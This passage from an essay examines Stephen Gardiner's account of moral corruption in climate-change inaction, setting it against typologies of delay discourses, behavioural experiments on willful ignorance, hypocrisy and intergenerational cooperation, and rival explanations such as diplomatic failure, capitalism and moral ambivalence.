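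The evidence of corruption would be the agency's failure to save for new foundations and what it told people about the wall, not the wall itself. An honest agency might well have raised the wall and saved up to rebuild later. If it put aside about £107 million a year for thirty years and earned 4 per cent above inflation, it would have the £6 billion in time. On the same assumptions, the whole plan would cost the equivalent of about £2.25 billion today, which is less than rebuilding at once.

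### The twelve discourses of delay

A listener usually hears an argument and has to guess at the reasoning behind it. Lamb and colleagues classified the arguments themselves. They began with a list drawn from their own expertise, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media coverage from four countries. They found twelve "discourses" that accept the reality of climate change but justify doing little about it. Each answers no to at least one of four questions:

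- **Is it our responsibility to act?** People may point to individual consumers, to other countries' larger emissions ("whataboutism"), or to rivals who would exploit any restraint (the "free rider" excuse).
- **Are transformative changes necessary?** They may rely on future technology, present fossil fuel companies as part of the solution, celebrate targets without acting on them ("all talk, little action"), or accept only voluntary measures ("no sticks, just carrots").
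- **Is action desirable, given its costs?** They may appeal to social justice or to people's well-being, or insist on policies so cautious that nobody could object ("policy perfectionism").
- **Is it still possible to prevent climate change?** They may say that societies cannot change so much, or that catastrophe is already certain ("doomism").

The two lists overlap most at "all talk, little action", which describes much the same behaviour as hypocrisy and shadow solutions. Lamb and colleagues' example is a British government reply to a specific parliamentary question, which praised the country's "world-leading record" without answering the question. In other cases, the same discourse can involve different mechanisms. When the British politician Nigel Farage said that his country produced only 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, he used a true figure to set aside the question of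 Britain's own duty, which looks like selective attention. Another speaker could make the same argument with a false figure, which would involve a different mechanism.

The typology of delay is easier to apply than Gardiner's list, because a listener can recognise an argument without knowing what the speaker wants or believes. Lamb and colleagues attribute no motives, and they accept that the discourses often contain partial truths and may come from people acting in good faith. They deliberately leave out denial of the science, doubts about the impacts and personal attacks on scientists, so their twelve discourses exclude much of unreasonable doubt. The typology also doesn't cover silence, as when the coastal board held three meetings about the harbour and nobody mentioned the wall. Labels can also make it too easy to dismiss a speaker. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that caution about losing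 public support can be sensible, but someone who has learned to call it "policy perfectionism" may no longer consider whether it is.

Gardiner's list also has gaps. It has no obvious place for doomism, since delusion involves a comforting belief and few people find catastrophe comforting. Despair can still be a convenient excuse, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The list also lacks a mechanism for shifting responsibility to others, a common way to weaken a moral demand without denying it. "Whataboutism" and the "free rider" excuse describe this shift much more precisely than selective attention does.

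Both classifications focus mainly on opponents of strong action. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, identifies three discourses by which supporters of action can also delay it. One is to insist on transformational change and reject smaller steps. Gardiner's advice to let the Paris Agreement go is open to this objection, since governments might abandon modest cuts while waiting for a better regime that never comes. He partly guards against this by allowing that his proposed global constitutional convention for future generations could develop alongside the Paris process.

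## What do experiments show about these ways of avoiding a moral demand?

Experimenters can test how excuses change behavior by giving some people an excuse and withholding it from others. Speeches and treaties rarely show what the people behind them would have done without one. Most of these experiments last a few minutes, involve a few dollars and have nothing to do with future generations. But they can test claims about ordinary people on which Gardiner's account partly rests, such as the claim that people who would otherwise behave decently will take an excuse if they find one.

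### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this claim in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) with a dictator game, in which one player divides money with a stranger who has no say. The dictator chose between option A, which paid her $6 and the stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. Spiekermann reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) that 74 per cent of dictators chose B.

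Other dictators faced the same choice without knowing how it would affect the other player. They knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but there was an even chance that the other player's payoffs were swapped, which would make A better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those chose A. Among dictators who clicked and found that A would pay the other player less, only 25 per cent chose it.

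The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version. A meta-analysis led by Linh Vu, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), combined 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided the information. In her summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports that 55 per cent of people shared when experimenters told them the consequences, compared with 39 per cent when they had to choose whether to find out. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to share than those who were told.

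These figures give a rough estimate of how many people use the excuse. Of 100 players, 60 look, and about 37 of them share. If the experimenters had told all 100 the facts, about 55 would have shared. Assuming that choosing to look does not itself make people more generous, about 18 of the 40 who did not look would have shared had they known, and the other 22 would have kept the money anyway. Those 18 resemble John Dashwood in that their conscience would move them to share if they knew the facts, but does not move them to find out.

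Some of the people who didn't click may only have been inattentive. Vu replies that if confusion explained all the ignorance, generous and selfish people would be equally likely to click. This reply isn't conclusive, because someone who cares little about the other player may also read the instructions less carefully, without wanting an excuse. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, accept that inattention may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. They found rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 per cent across fourteen published articles, and list several settings where the effect did not appear, including Norwegian samples and some donation tasks.

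How many players stay ignorant depends heavily on how the screen presents the choice. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when players had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. When ignorance was the default, players still readily clicked past it if it no longer gave them an excuse for selfishness. Inattention could explain the drops in ignorance, but it is hard to square with this last result.

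The game is a fairly direct test of selective attention, because the player stays on the subject but avoids the one fact that would place a moral demand on her. People can also avoid such facts without refusing information outright. *Willful inattention*, by Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues, defines its title phrase as paying less attention than usual to something visible because one would rather avoid it. A minister might do this by skimming the last ten pages of a briefing.

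### Changing the rule

A player who avoids a fact may still have an accurate idea of fairness. Moral corruption also involves changing one's idea of what morality requires. An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, comes closer to testing this kind of change.

Konow had people stuff ten letters into envelopes, with enough time for everyone to finish. He then credited them at arbitrary rates, 55 to 75 cents a letter for the "dictators", who would later divide the joint earnings, and 25 to 45 cents for their partners. He told them the rates had nothing to do with performance. The dictators kept 59 per cent of the joint earnings on average.

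That could be plain selfishness, but Konow then surprised the dictators by asking them to divide money between two strangers who had received the same unequal rates. On average, they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate, though they had nothing to gain. People who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Among dictators whose choices fitted the theory, 39 per cent showed the bias. They had apparently adopted a rule that suited them and believed it at least long enough to apply it to other people's money. Spiekermann cannot fully exclude the possibility that the dictators instead sided with the stranger whose position resembled their own.

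Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez found a similar bias in beliefs about other people's standards. One player proposed how to split $10, and the other could accept or reject it. The proposer could offer $5, offer $2 and keep $8, or flip a coin to choose between those two splits. The coin flip favours the proposer, who gets $6.50 on average. Eighty-one per cent of proposers considered the coin flip fair, against 51 per cent of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would call it fair, while receivers guessed 46 per cent.

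The hidden-information game is harder to interpret. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some players sincerely believe they owe a stranger help only when they are certain of helping. These players don't stay ignorant to suppress their sense of fairness, since they think fairness requires less of them under uncertainty. But this belief is convenient for players who could remove the uncertainty with one click.

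### The coin that nearly always wins

Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied people who want credit for fairness without making the sacrifices it requires. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies in which 80 women students each assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task, though only one later said that this was the moral thing to do.

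In the next study the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped one in private, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been only about 1 per cent.

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three larger online versions in which 1,151 people divided a five-minute and a twenty-minute arithmetic task. Among those who chose to let a coin or a computerised randomiser decide, 68, 88 and 69 per cent took the short task in the three studies. If chance gave half of them the short task, roughly 154 people, or about 13 per cent of all participants, lost the draw and took the short task anyway. Another 491, or 43 per cent, gave themselves the short task without pretending to be fair.

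These proportions suggest that open selfishness is more common than hypocrisy when little is at stake and nobody is watching. With only fifteen minutes of arithmetic at stake, many participants were what Gardiner would call ruthless and felt no need for an excuse. In the second study, however, most people chose the randomiser, and the estimated number of cheats exceeded the number of openly selfish participants. When Dong and colleagues tried making people feel morally superior, those people became less likely to take the short task openly, but no less likely to cheat after using the randomiser. In the first two studies, the drop in open selfishness was greatest among people who identified strongly with moral values.

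Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered whether people who cheat misperceive their behaviour as moral or avoid comparing it with their standards. Their first two studies supported only the second explanation. This is some evidence against explaining hypocrisy by delusion, since people can apparently keep an accurate standard and an accurate memory of what they did as long as they don't compare the two. In two further studies, Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), found no support for the idea that people cheat because they forget the social standard.

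Other findings about hypocrisy have been harder to replicate. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported in 2007 that people forgive wrongs by members of their own group more readily than the same wrongs by outsiders. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* did not reproduce this result in two experiments with over 600 Americans each, though it found other kinds of group bias. The evidence therefore does not support treating "moral hypocrisy" as a single well-established effect.

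### When a small remedy displaces a large one

Complacency is harder to study in a dictator game, because the complacent person believes somebody is already dealing with the problem. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, tested something close to complacency in two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people. Some participants read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, while others read about taxes and other systemic measures. Those who read about individual-level policies were more likely to propose such policies and to hold individuals responsible for the problem.

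Two members of that team had earlier compared a carbon tax with a "nudge", a rule that households get renewable electricity unless they opt out. In the first of six experiments, 70 per cent of respondents supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer, but 55 per cent did when they could also choose the nudge. A larger repeat of this experiment found a drop from 72 to 63 per cent, which chance could more easily explain. In another experiment, support for a tax that the researchers described as painful fell from 45 to 26 per cent when the alternative was the green nudge. It stayed at 44 per cent when the alternative was a nudge for retirement saving, so people were not just reluctant to choose two policies at once. Even among graduates of a public policy school, 76 per cent supported the tax if they considered it first and 59 per cent if they considered the nudge first.

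This looks like a small-scale shadow solution, in which a cheap measure replaces an effective one. But the last experiment in the series makes corruption a less certain explanation. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 per cent. People who wanted an excuse would presumably have found another one, so many respondents seem to have been honestly mistaken about the nudge. Cost still mattered to them, because support rose by about as much when the researchers instead pointed out that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes.

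The effect does not appear everywhere. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Participants saw different mixtures of individual and systemic policies, and the mixture did not detectably change their support for systemic policies. However, they rated lists of policies rather than choosing between a nudge and a tax, so the study is stronger evidence against a general distraction effect than against the narrower finding about the nudge.

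American evidence from the same year points the other way. In *Climate Action Literacy Interventions Increase Commitments to More Effective Mitigation Behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues taught people which lifestyle changes reduce emissions most. The lessons increased commitment to the more effective changes. They also reduced commitment to collective action, as one of the researchers, Madalina Vlasceanu, explained in Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires*.

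Moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a later lapse, would explain some of these results. For example, someone who has recycled all week may feel free to fly at the weekend. A 2015 meta-analysis by Irene Blanken and colleagues put the average effect at about 0.31 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott argued in 2019 that journals had inflated this figure by favouring positive results. Their two corrections reduced it to 0.18 and −0.05, the latter practically zero. A 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues put the effect at 0.11. Direct replications have also failed, including attempts to repeat a well-known finding that buying green products makes people more likely to cheat. Licensing may occur in some circumstances, but the evidence is too uncertain to support a claim about how whole societies excuse themselves.

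A related idea, the "finite pool of worry", holds that people can worry about only so much, so a new concern displaces an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that public and media attention to climate change fell as attention moved to the virus, while concern about the climate stayed stable. This suggests that attention is limited, rather than worry. Distraction can still work, because a parliament can neglect a risk that most of its members worry about, but their concern may survive the interruption. The pandemic was also a real emergency, so the finding may not apply to deliberate attempts to change the subject.

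### A game with generations in it

None of these studies gives one generation power over the next. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), designed a game that does. It closely resembles Gardiner's Pure Intergenerational Problem:

1. Five strangers share a pool of 100 units, and each can take between 0 and 20.
2. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five people.
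3. If they take more than 50, the pool stays empty and every later group gets nothing.
4. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five generations on average.

The researchers recruited Americans through an online labour market and paid them 50 cents, plus up to a dollar depending on the game. A fair share was 10 units, so holding back cost a player about 50 cents. No player gained from her own restraint or that of others in her group, because all the benefit went to later groups. If every generation held back, the groups together could expect 250 units, compared with 100 if the first generation took everything.

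When players decided individually, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer and 32 per cent took more, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two pools were full at the third generation and none at the fourth.

Probability explains most of this. If 68 per cent of people show restraint, the chance that all five members of a random group do so is about 15 per cent. One person who takes 20 units while the others take 10 brings the total to 60 and ruins the pool for everyone who comes later.

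In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median (the middle one) of the five proposals, so three restrained players could overrule two greedy ones. All 20 pools survived in every generation. If the share of restrained players had stayed at 68 per cent, the median rule would have raised a pool's chance of surviving a generation from about 15 to about 81 per cent. That share also rose to 88 per cent, which would bring the chance to nearly 99 per cent.

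Hauser and colleagues attribute this further rise to people who are willing to hold back if others do, and who no longer feared being the only ones. In a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, they leave open whether the vote also made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

Voting worked well only when it bound all five players. When three players voted and the other two took what they liked, most pools failed. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. The researchers compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only some countries.

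### A corrupt majority or a selfish minority?

The game appears to support the view that inaction results from a selfish minority and weak institutions. Most players were willing to pay to benefit strangers they would never meet, but they failed because they had no means of restraining the rest. Gardiner calls this diagnosis obliviousness. The game gives much less support to the idea that most people are looking for a way to avoid the moral demand.

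But the design gave players very few excuses for crossing the threshold. The instructions stated exactly where it was and what would happen to later groups if players crossed it, so nobody could claim that the science was unsettled, that the next group would be richer, or that someone would invent a way to refill the pool. The hidden-information game suggests that some of the majority who showed restraint would have used such an excuse if one had been available.

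Restraint also cost little, and the majority shrank when it cost more. In two further versions with voting, the researchers lowered the threshold to 40 and then 30 units, which cut a fair share to 8 and then 6. Each step reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Voters facing a large cut in their standard of living might well behave differently from people giving up 50 cents.

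The success of voting makes real inaction harder to explain. Many rich countries held binding elections throughout the decades in which they failed to control their emissions. If most of their voters were like the players, and saw the choice as clearly, these countries should have done better. Hauser and colleagues report that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, but such comparisons can't show that democracy is the cause. Part of the explanation for inaction is surely that no vote binds all countries at once. Excuses and the cost of acting could also contribute.

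Giving players a personal stake can also increase cooperation. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) told some players that they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These players cooperated more, except when recordings of people chatting played in the background. The researchers think the chatter suggested a crowd, and so a smaller chance of benefiting later.

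### Biased reasoning or different trust?

Researchers have studied unreasonable doubt extensively under the name of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. In a typical study, people read the same evidence, and those who dislike its conclusion rate it as weaker than others do. The obvious explanation is that their wishes distort their judgement.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that motivated reasoning is often an unproven explanation. People who only want to be accurate will also disagree about evidence if they trust different sources. Suppose two residents of the town with the buried waste both start out thinking the wells are as likely to be safe as threatened. The first trusts the hydrologist, and thinks her warning is nine times as likely if the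 threat is real as if it is not. The second believes that hydrologists earn their living from clean-ups and would give much the same warning either way, so she thinks the warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the threat is real. After reading it, he should be 90 per cent sure of the threat, and she should be 55 per cent sure.

Neither resident has reasoned badly, given what they believed about hydrologists. But a researcher who knew only that the second resident would pay more tax and had dismissed the report would probably conclude that the tax had biased her. The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. A warning from someone she trusts, such as the factory's own engineer, should persuade her if she wants the truth, but will be much less persuasive if she wants to keep her money.

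The objection does not fully excuse her, because people can also choose whom to trust based on what is convenient. If she began to doubt hydrologists on the day the council announced the levy, her distrust also needs explaining. A survey taken after that day would record sincere distrust of hydrologists but would not show why it began.

Konow's design avoids most of this problem. His dictators did not arrive at the laboratory believing that arbitrary pay rates reflect what people deserve, and the comparison group shows what they would probably have thought without a stake. Experimenters can randomly assign people a stake of a few dollars for stuffing envelopes, but not ownership of a coal mine or birth in 2150, so the cleanest evidence of distorted judgement comes from situations very unlike those Gardiner describes.

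### Bandura's moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a rival list over several decades. He held that anticipating guilt normally restrains people from doing wrong, and that "moral disengagement" removes this restraint. He identified eight ways people disengage. They can give harmful conduct a moral justification, rename it in milder words, or compare it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to an authority or spread it across a group. They can ignore or play down the consequences, and they can dehumanise the victims or blame them.

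Several of Bandura's mechanisms match Gardiner's. Ignoring the consequences is much like selective attention, and a government that compares its record with a worse one is encouraging complacency. Bandura also includes shifting responsibility, which Gardiner's list ought to include but doesn't. However, Bandura's list has no clear place for pandering, hypocrisy, or changing the subject before anyone has raised the question of guilt.

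The two accounts also differ on whether a person's standards change. In Bandura's, they can stay the same while she stops applying them to a particular act, whereas in Gardiner's they change to suit her. Batson's cheats fit Bandura's account better because they avoided comparing their conduct with their standards. Konow's dictators applied their new rule to strangers, which fits Gardiner's account better.

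Bandura's account has more direct experimental support on responsibility. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1975, students punished other people's poor decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others, and also when they had overheard someone describe the victims in degrading terms. The second finding doesn't apply well to future people, because they are rarely degraded and usually not described.

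### How much evidence each mechanism has

| Mechanism | Closest experimental evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | People decline free information about harm to another player | Direct and well replicated, though some of it is simple inattention |
| Hypocrisy | People choose a fair procedure, then ignore its result | Direct; the pattern recurs in larger online samples |
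| False witness | The same people misreport the coin flip | Direct for small private lies, not for public claims |
| Delusion | Konow's dictators believe a rule that favours them | Direct for beliefs about fairness, weaker for beliefs about facts |
| Complacency | A nudge lowers support for a tax | Mixed, and often an honest mistake |
| Distraction | Attention to climate change fell during the pandemic | Indirect; nobody was avoiding a demand |
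| Unreasonable doubt | People rate unwelcome evidence as weaker | Indirect, because different trust could explain it |
| Unwarranted deference | Bandura's students were harsher when they shared responsibility | Indirect; they shared the decision and did not leave it to an expert |
| Pandering | None of these experiments has a speaker seeking an audience's favour | No direct evidence here |

Another experiment, by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner and also described by Spiekermann, examined how often people mislead others when they think nobody will find out. Through a German newspaper's website, 701 members of the public divided either €1,000 or €3,000. Someone with €3,000 could give exactly €500 and let the recipient think it was half of €1,000. When recipients would not learn the true amount, 7.6 per cent did this, compared with 2.6 per cent when they would. The effect is real but small,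 and most people who could deceive in this way did not.

### From a few minutes to several generations

Experiments could overstate people's selfishness, since strangers dividing a few dollars online have less reason to be generous than parents thinking about their grandchildren. They could also understate it, especially when researchers only ask people what they would do. In the study *What we say and what we do*, people could keep up to £20, but keeping money meant harm to someone else. Among those who imagined the choice, 7 per cent said they would keep any money. Everyone who faced the real choice kept some, £12.52 on average. The carbon tax experiments likewise measured what people said they would support, and those people would never have to pay the tax.

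Gardiner's mechanisms also develop over years and among many people. A dictator in the hidden-information game has only the excuse the experimenter provides, and nobody to discuss it with. A citizen hears dozens of excuses from newspapers, politicians and friends who share her interest in believing them. When one fails, she can switch to another. No experiment described here shows people doing that, so these studies are much stronger evidence that individuals use excuses than that a generation builds up a stock of them.

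A closer test would combine the two best designs by adding a hidden fact to the intergenerational game. Players would vote on how much to take, knowing only that there was an even chance that overuse would harm the next group, and could click to find out whether it would. My rough guess is that the chance to stay ignorant would lower the share of restrained voters by 16 percentage points, as it lowers sharing in the dictator game. That share would then fall from 88 to 72 per cent, still a large majority, but a pool's chance of lasting fifteen generations would fall from about 81 to about 11 per cent, because the pool would run out the first time greedy players won a vote.

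## When is a charge of moral corruption justified, and what else could explain inaction?

In the town with the buried waste, the engineer who says a barrier can wait works for the factory. That is a good reason to check his figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Before accusing him of corruption, a critic must find a mistake in his argument. His ties to the factory can then help explain why he made it, and the neighbours' dread of the tax can help explain why they were so quick to believe him.

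An accuser also has to show that the accused has the duty they are said to be evading. Otherwise the reasoning is circular. Suppose a resident denies that she owes anything to people sixty years from now. She may well be wrong, but if campaigners treat her denial as a symptom of corruption and then cite that corruption as a reason to ignore her, nothing she says can count in her favour.

People can also make the charge against almost anyone. In 2026 the first issue of the *Canadian Journal of Environmental Philosophy* carried four commentaries on "We Never Had Paris", with Gardiner's replies. In those replies, Gardiner suggests that explaining everything by a familiar theory, such as a critique of capitalism, can amount to moral corruption. He says that too much introspection by people who care about the climate might also do so, and that loose talk of "self-interest" could become a vehicle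 for it. He hedges all these suggestions, and each may be true of some people. But a charge that can be made against such different people needs a strict test.

### A standard for the charge

Gardiner does not lay down a formal standard. A workable one would require the accuser to show four things:

1. The argument fails on its merits.
2. The mistake favours the person who makes or accepts it.
3. That person reasons differently about comparable cases in which her interests are different.
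4. She has heard the correction, and her conduct stays the same.

None of these is strong evidence by itself. Suppose 100 people have each made a mistake about a long-term risk, 80 of them honestly and 20 because the mistake suited them. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the people who make them, about 40 of the 80 will have made a mistake in their own favour, as will all 20 of the others. Someone who accused all 60 of moral corruption would be wrong in about 40 cases.

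Now suppose that a quarter of those 40 honest people and four-fifths of the 20 corrupt ones treat comparable cases differently. That leaves 10 honest people and 16 corrupt ones. If a fifth of the 10 and three-quarters of the 16 carry on as before after being corrected, 2 and 12 remain. An accuser who insisted on all four conditions would be right about 12 of the 14 people she accused, but she would miss 8 corrupt people. The figures are invented and assume that the conditions are independent, but they show why it is worth waiting for evidence of the third and fourth.

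The fourth condition needs some care, because people may keep a policy after losing an argument if they have a better reason for it. They should then be able to state that reason, and it should be harder to refute than the first.

### Planning for failure

An argument that Gardiner calls "Arm the Future" is a useful test case. Its premise is that governments will probably fail to cut emissions in time, and its conclusion is that scientists should study geoengineering now in case future generations need it in an emergency. The usual geoengineering proposal is to reflect some sunlight back into space.

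The simple version of the argument does fail on the first condition. A decent scheme would need compensation for people whose rainfall it changed, a plan for stopping safely and a legitimate body to run it. The political inertia that blocks emissions cuts would probably block these as well. Gardiner calls this the paradox of political inertia, because advocates take inertia very seriously as a reason for geoengineering but forget about it when they describe the scheme. He accepts that a scheme that met these needs could be justified, but thinks governments are unlikely to adopt it.

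The mistake also benefits the governments that accept it, since a research programme costs little and makes delay look prudent. The evidence on the third condition is less clear. Gardiner points out that if the likely failure of climate talks is a reason to prepare a back-up plan, it is at least as good a reason to design new institutions. Someone who wants only the technology has to explain why. She may have an honest explanation, because one country could put reflective particles into the stratosphere by itself, whereas new global institutions need many countries to agree.

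Nobody has yet shown that the fourth condition holds. A panel at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, proposed that a "coalition of the willing" should cooperate on geoengineering, and membership seemed to require scientific and other resources that poor countries lack. Gardiner withdrew from the report, largely for this reason. The episode shows that influential people were considering a narrow version of the policy, which is enough to justify a warning. An accusation would be premature without evidence that governments would stick to that version after hearing what was wrong with it.

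That distinction partly answers Christopher Preston's worry that talk of moral corruption is politically harmful, because well-meaning researchers become defensive when told that their real aim is to avoid cutting emissions. Gardiner replies that many scientists already fear that others will misuse their work, and that his analysis expresses this fear. How critics phrase their objection still matters, because saying that an argument is bad and dangerously convenient requires only the first two conditions and doesn't accuse anyone.

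### Ordinary diplomatic failure

Even where all four conditions hold, corruption may explain little of the inaction. A government can have dishonest reasons for a policy it would have adopted anyway. The other explanations therefore matter even to someone who finds corruption in every case.

Shahar and Schmidtz think climate diplomacy failed for ordinary reasons. Leaders win applause for promises and then leave office. The next government finds those promises expensive to keep and can dismiss them as empty talk. Nobody is in a clear position to decide for the United States, China and India. These problems can arise even if nobody distorts their moral thinking.

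Shahar and Schmidtz contrast the climate with the ozone layer. American and European companies at first resisted controls on chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that were eroding the ozone layer. American producers began to support controls once they had developed new technology and faced local regulation, because they wanted their competitors to face the same rules. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Diplomats still had to bargain hard, but Shahar and Schmidtz think the treaty worked mainly because technology and local policy had already made cooperation cheaper.

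Gardiner replies that he takes no position in his analysis on whether global diplomacy normally fails. He also notes that anyone who admires the Montreal Protocol must think diplomacy can succeed when incentives align. That leaves the question of why incentives have not aligned on climate change.

The success of the Montreal Protocol doesn't show whether moral corruption or weak treaties better explain inaction, because it is consistent with both. The substitutes were affordable, and ozone loss threatened to cause skin cancer in people already alive, so even a government that ignored future generations had reason to act. A long-term problem that needs no diplomacy would be a better test. If a country also neglects its own nuclear waste or eroding soil, weak treaties can't be the reason. Gardiner defers the wider comparison with other failures of diplomacy.

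### Profits and cheap energy

Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, accepts Gardiner's analysis but thinks it is incomplete without what he calls "economic corruption". Private companies make many of the largest investment decisions, and they are expected to put profit before a stable climate. Governments depend on them for taxes and jobs, so a company can weaken a climate law by threatening to move abroad, as well as by lobbying and funding election campaigns. Fritsch cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that fossil fuels received $7 trillion in subsidies in 2022. Most of that sum is damage to health and the climate that fuel prices leave out, rather than cash from governments, but it shows how much of the cost falls on other people.

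The name "economic corruption" is confusing, because an oil company can drill for profit without distorting anyone's idea of right and wrong. Its directors may never ask whether drilling is wrong. Fritsch has described something other than moral corruption that causes inaction, and it could persist even if every citizen reasoned perfectly about what they owe the future. The two causes can also reinforce each other, as when companies pay for excuses and the public accepts them more readily because it likes cheap fuel.

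Gardiner answers that he has always counted markets among the short-sighted institutions. He worries more about people who blame only capitalism. The Soviet economies had a poor environmental record, and states own some of today's most powerful fossil fuel companies, so a revolution could replace capitalism without ending buck-passing. Fritsch mostly agrees. He quotes the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who conceded that any economic system can impose burdens on later generations but thought capitalism especially prone to it. Testing whether capitalism is more prone would require comparing private and state-owned producers in similar conditions, which neither Fritsch nor Gardiner does.

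Darrel Moellendorf is more hopeful. According to Fritsch, he argued in 2022 that renewable energy has become cheaper than fossil fuel, so cutting emissions no longer means that the present generation pays while only later ones benefit. In Gardiner's model, this would remove the gain of 10 from polluting, so even a selfish generation would choose not to pollute.

Fritsch replies that investors look for profit, not low prices. He relies on *The Price Is Wrong* by Brett Christophers, who argues that fossil fuels will remain the more profitable investment unless states intervene on a massive scale. Emissions and investment in new fossil fuel projects have both risen since the Paris Agreement.

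Whether a power plant has already been built also matters. Suppose, with invented prices, that a unit of electricity costs 4p from a new solar farm, 6p from a new coal plant and 3p from an existing coal plant. Nobody would build a new coal plant at these prices, but the existing one would stay open because replacing it with solar would cost an extra penny a unit. Moellendorf would then be right about building new coal plants but wrong about closing existing ones.

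The second kind of decision may be more important. David Weisbach, who wants climate policy to rest on self-interest, insists that countries won't scrap plants that work well. But Gardiner notes that, by Weisbach's own account, existing plants and other infrastructure will emit most of the carbon dioxide that the world can release and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. If both claims are true, policy based on self-interest alone will probably miss that target.

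Gardiner argues against views like Moellendorf's that if action serves the present generation's interests, the case was never a true instance of the tyranny of the contemporary, and solving it shows only that people can look after themselves. That is fair, but it concedes much of Moellendorf's point. Where cheap clean energy narrows the conflict between generations, people should also need fewer excuses. If Gardiner is right about where excuses come from, people should argue more honestly in public about electricity as solar power gets cheaper, but not about flying or old coal plants.

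### Torn people and partial governments

Hourdequin suggests that moral corruption sometimes reflects moral ambivalence, in which people hold conflicting values and are unsure how to rank them. For example, a parent may worry about the climate but also want to support her daughter's sport, which means travelling to distant competitions. A university with sustainability goals may consider selling its fossil fuel shares but worry about the political and financial consequences.

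Hourdequin describes several habits that result from this. In what she calls the handoff approach, lecturers tell students that the outlook is dire and then assure them that their generation can solve the problem. Adults who care about the climate train the young to fit into the institutions that are damaging it. Officials insist there is no alternative, for example by claiming that people will never give up their cars.

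An ambivalent person still feels the moral claim she fails to act on, whereas John Dashwood came to believe he owed his sisters next to nothing. But as Hourdequin points out, the habits all tend to settle the conflict in favour of the status quo. Someone really unsure how to rank two values would sometimes choose against the status quo. If the daughter never misses a tournament and the university never sells a share, their ambivalence has probably become an excuse.

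Gardiner agrees that the handoff and the "no alternative" argument are common. He is less sure about Hourdequin's focus on "the currently empowered", people with the capacity and the desire to act. It isn't clear whether these are billionaires, the middle class or most adults who can vote. He also fears that asking concerned people to sort out their inner conflicts will distract from economic structures and the largest polluters, and that demands for personal purity will put off possible allies.

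In 2013 Di Paola had put a similar question to Gardiner. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, "we" sometimes means individuals and sometimes the affluent, the present generation, national institutions or the whole of humanity. Di Paola thinks businesses owe their first duty to living shareholders and governments to living citizens, so both may be doing their job when they look no further ahead. Individuals have less of an excuse, because many people think personal morality should be impartial between times and places. But it is unclear whether individuals have any duties about the climate, since no one person's emissions make a significant difference.

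Gardiner treats his loose use of "we" as part of a deliberate effort to describe the problem without taking sides in theoretical disputes. A loose "we" works for describing a temptation, which many kinds of people can share, but not for making an accusation, because a company, a voter and a minister have different duties and powers.

Di Paola's defence of governments also has limits. A government's duty to living citizens may justify giving later people less help, but it is a much weaker reason for doing them serious harm. Similarly, a solicitor ought to put her client first, but she may not poison a neighbour's well to save the client money. The defence would therefore be stronger for a town that declined to build a library for later residents than for one that left them contaminated water.

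### What would count against Gardiner's account?

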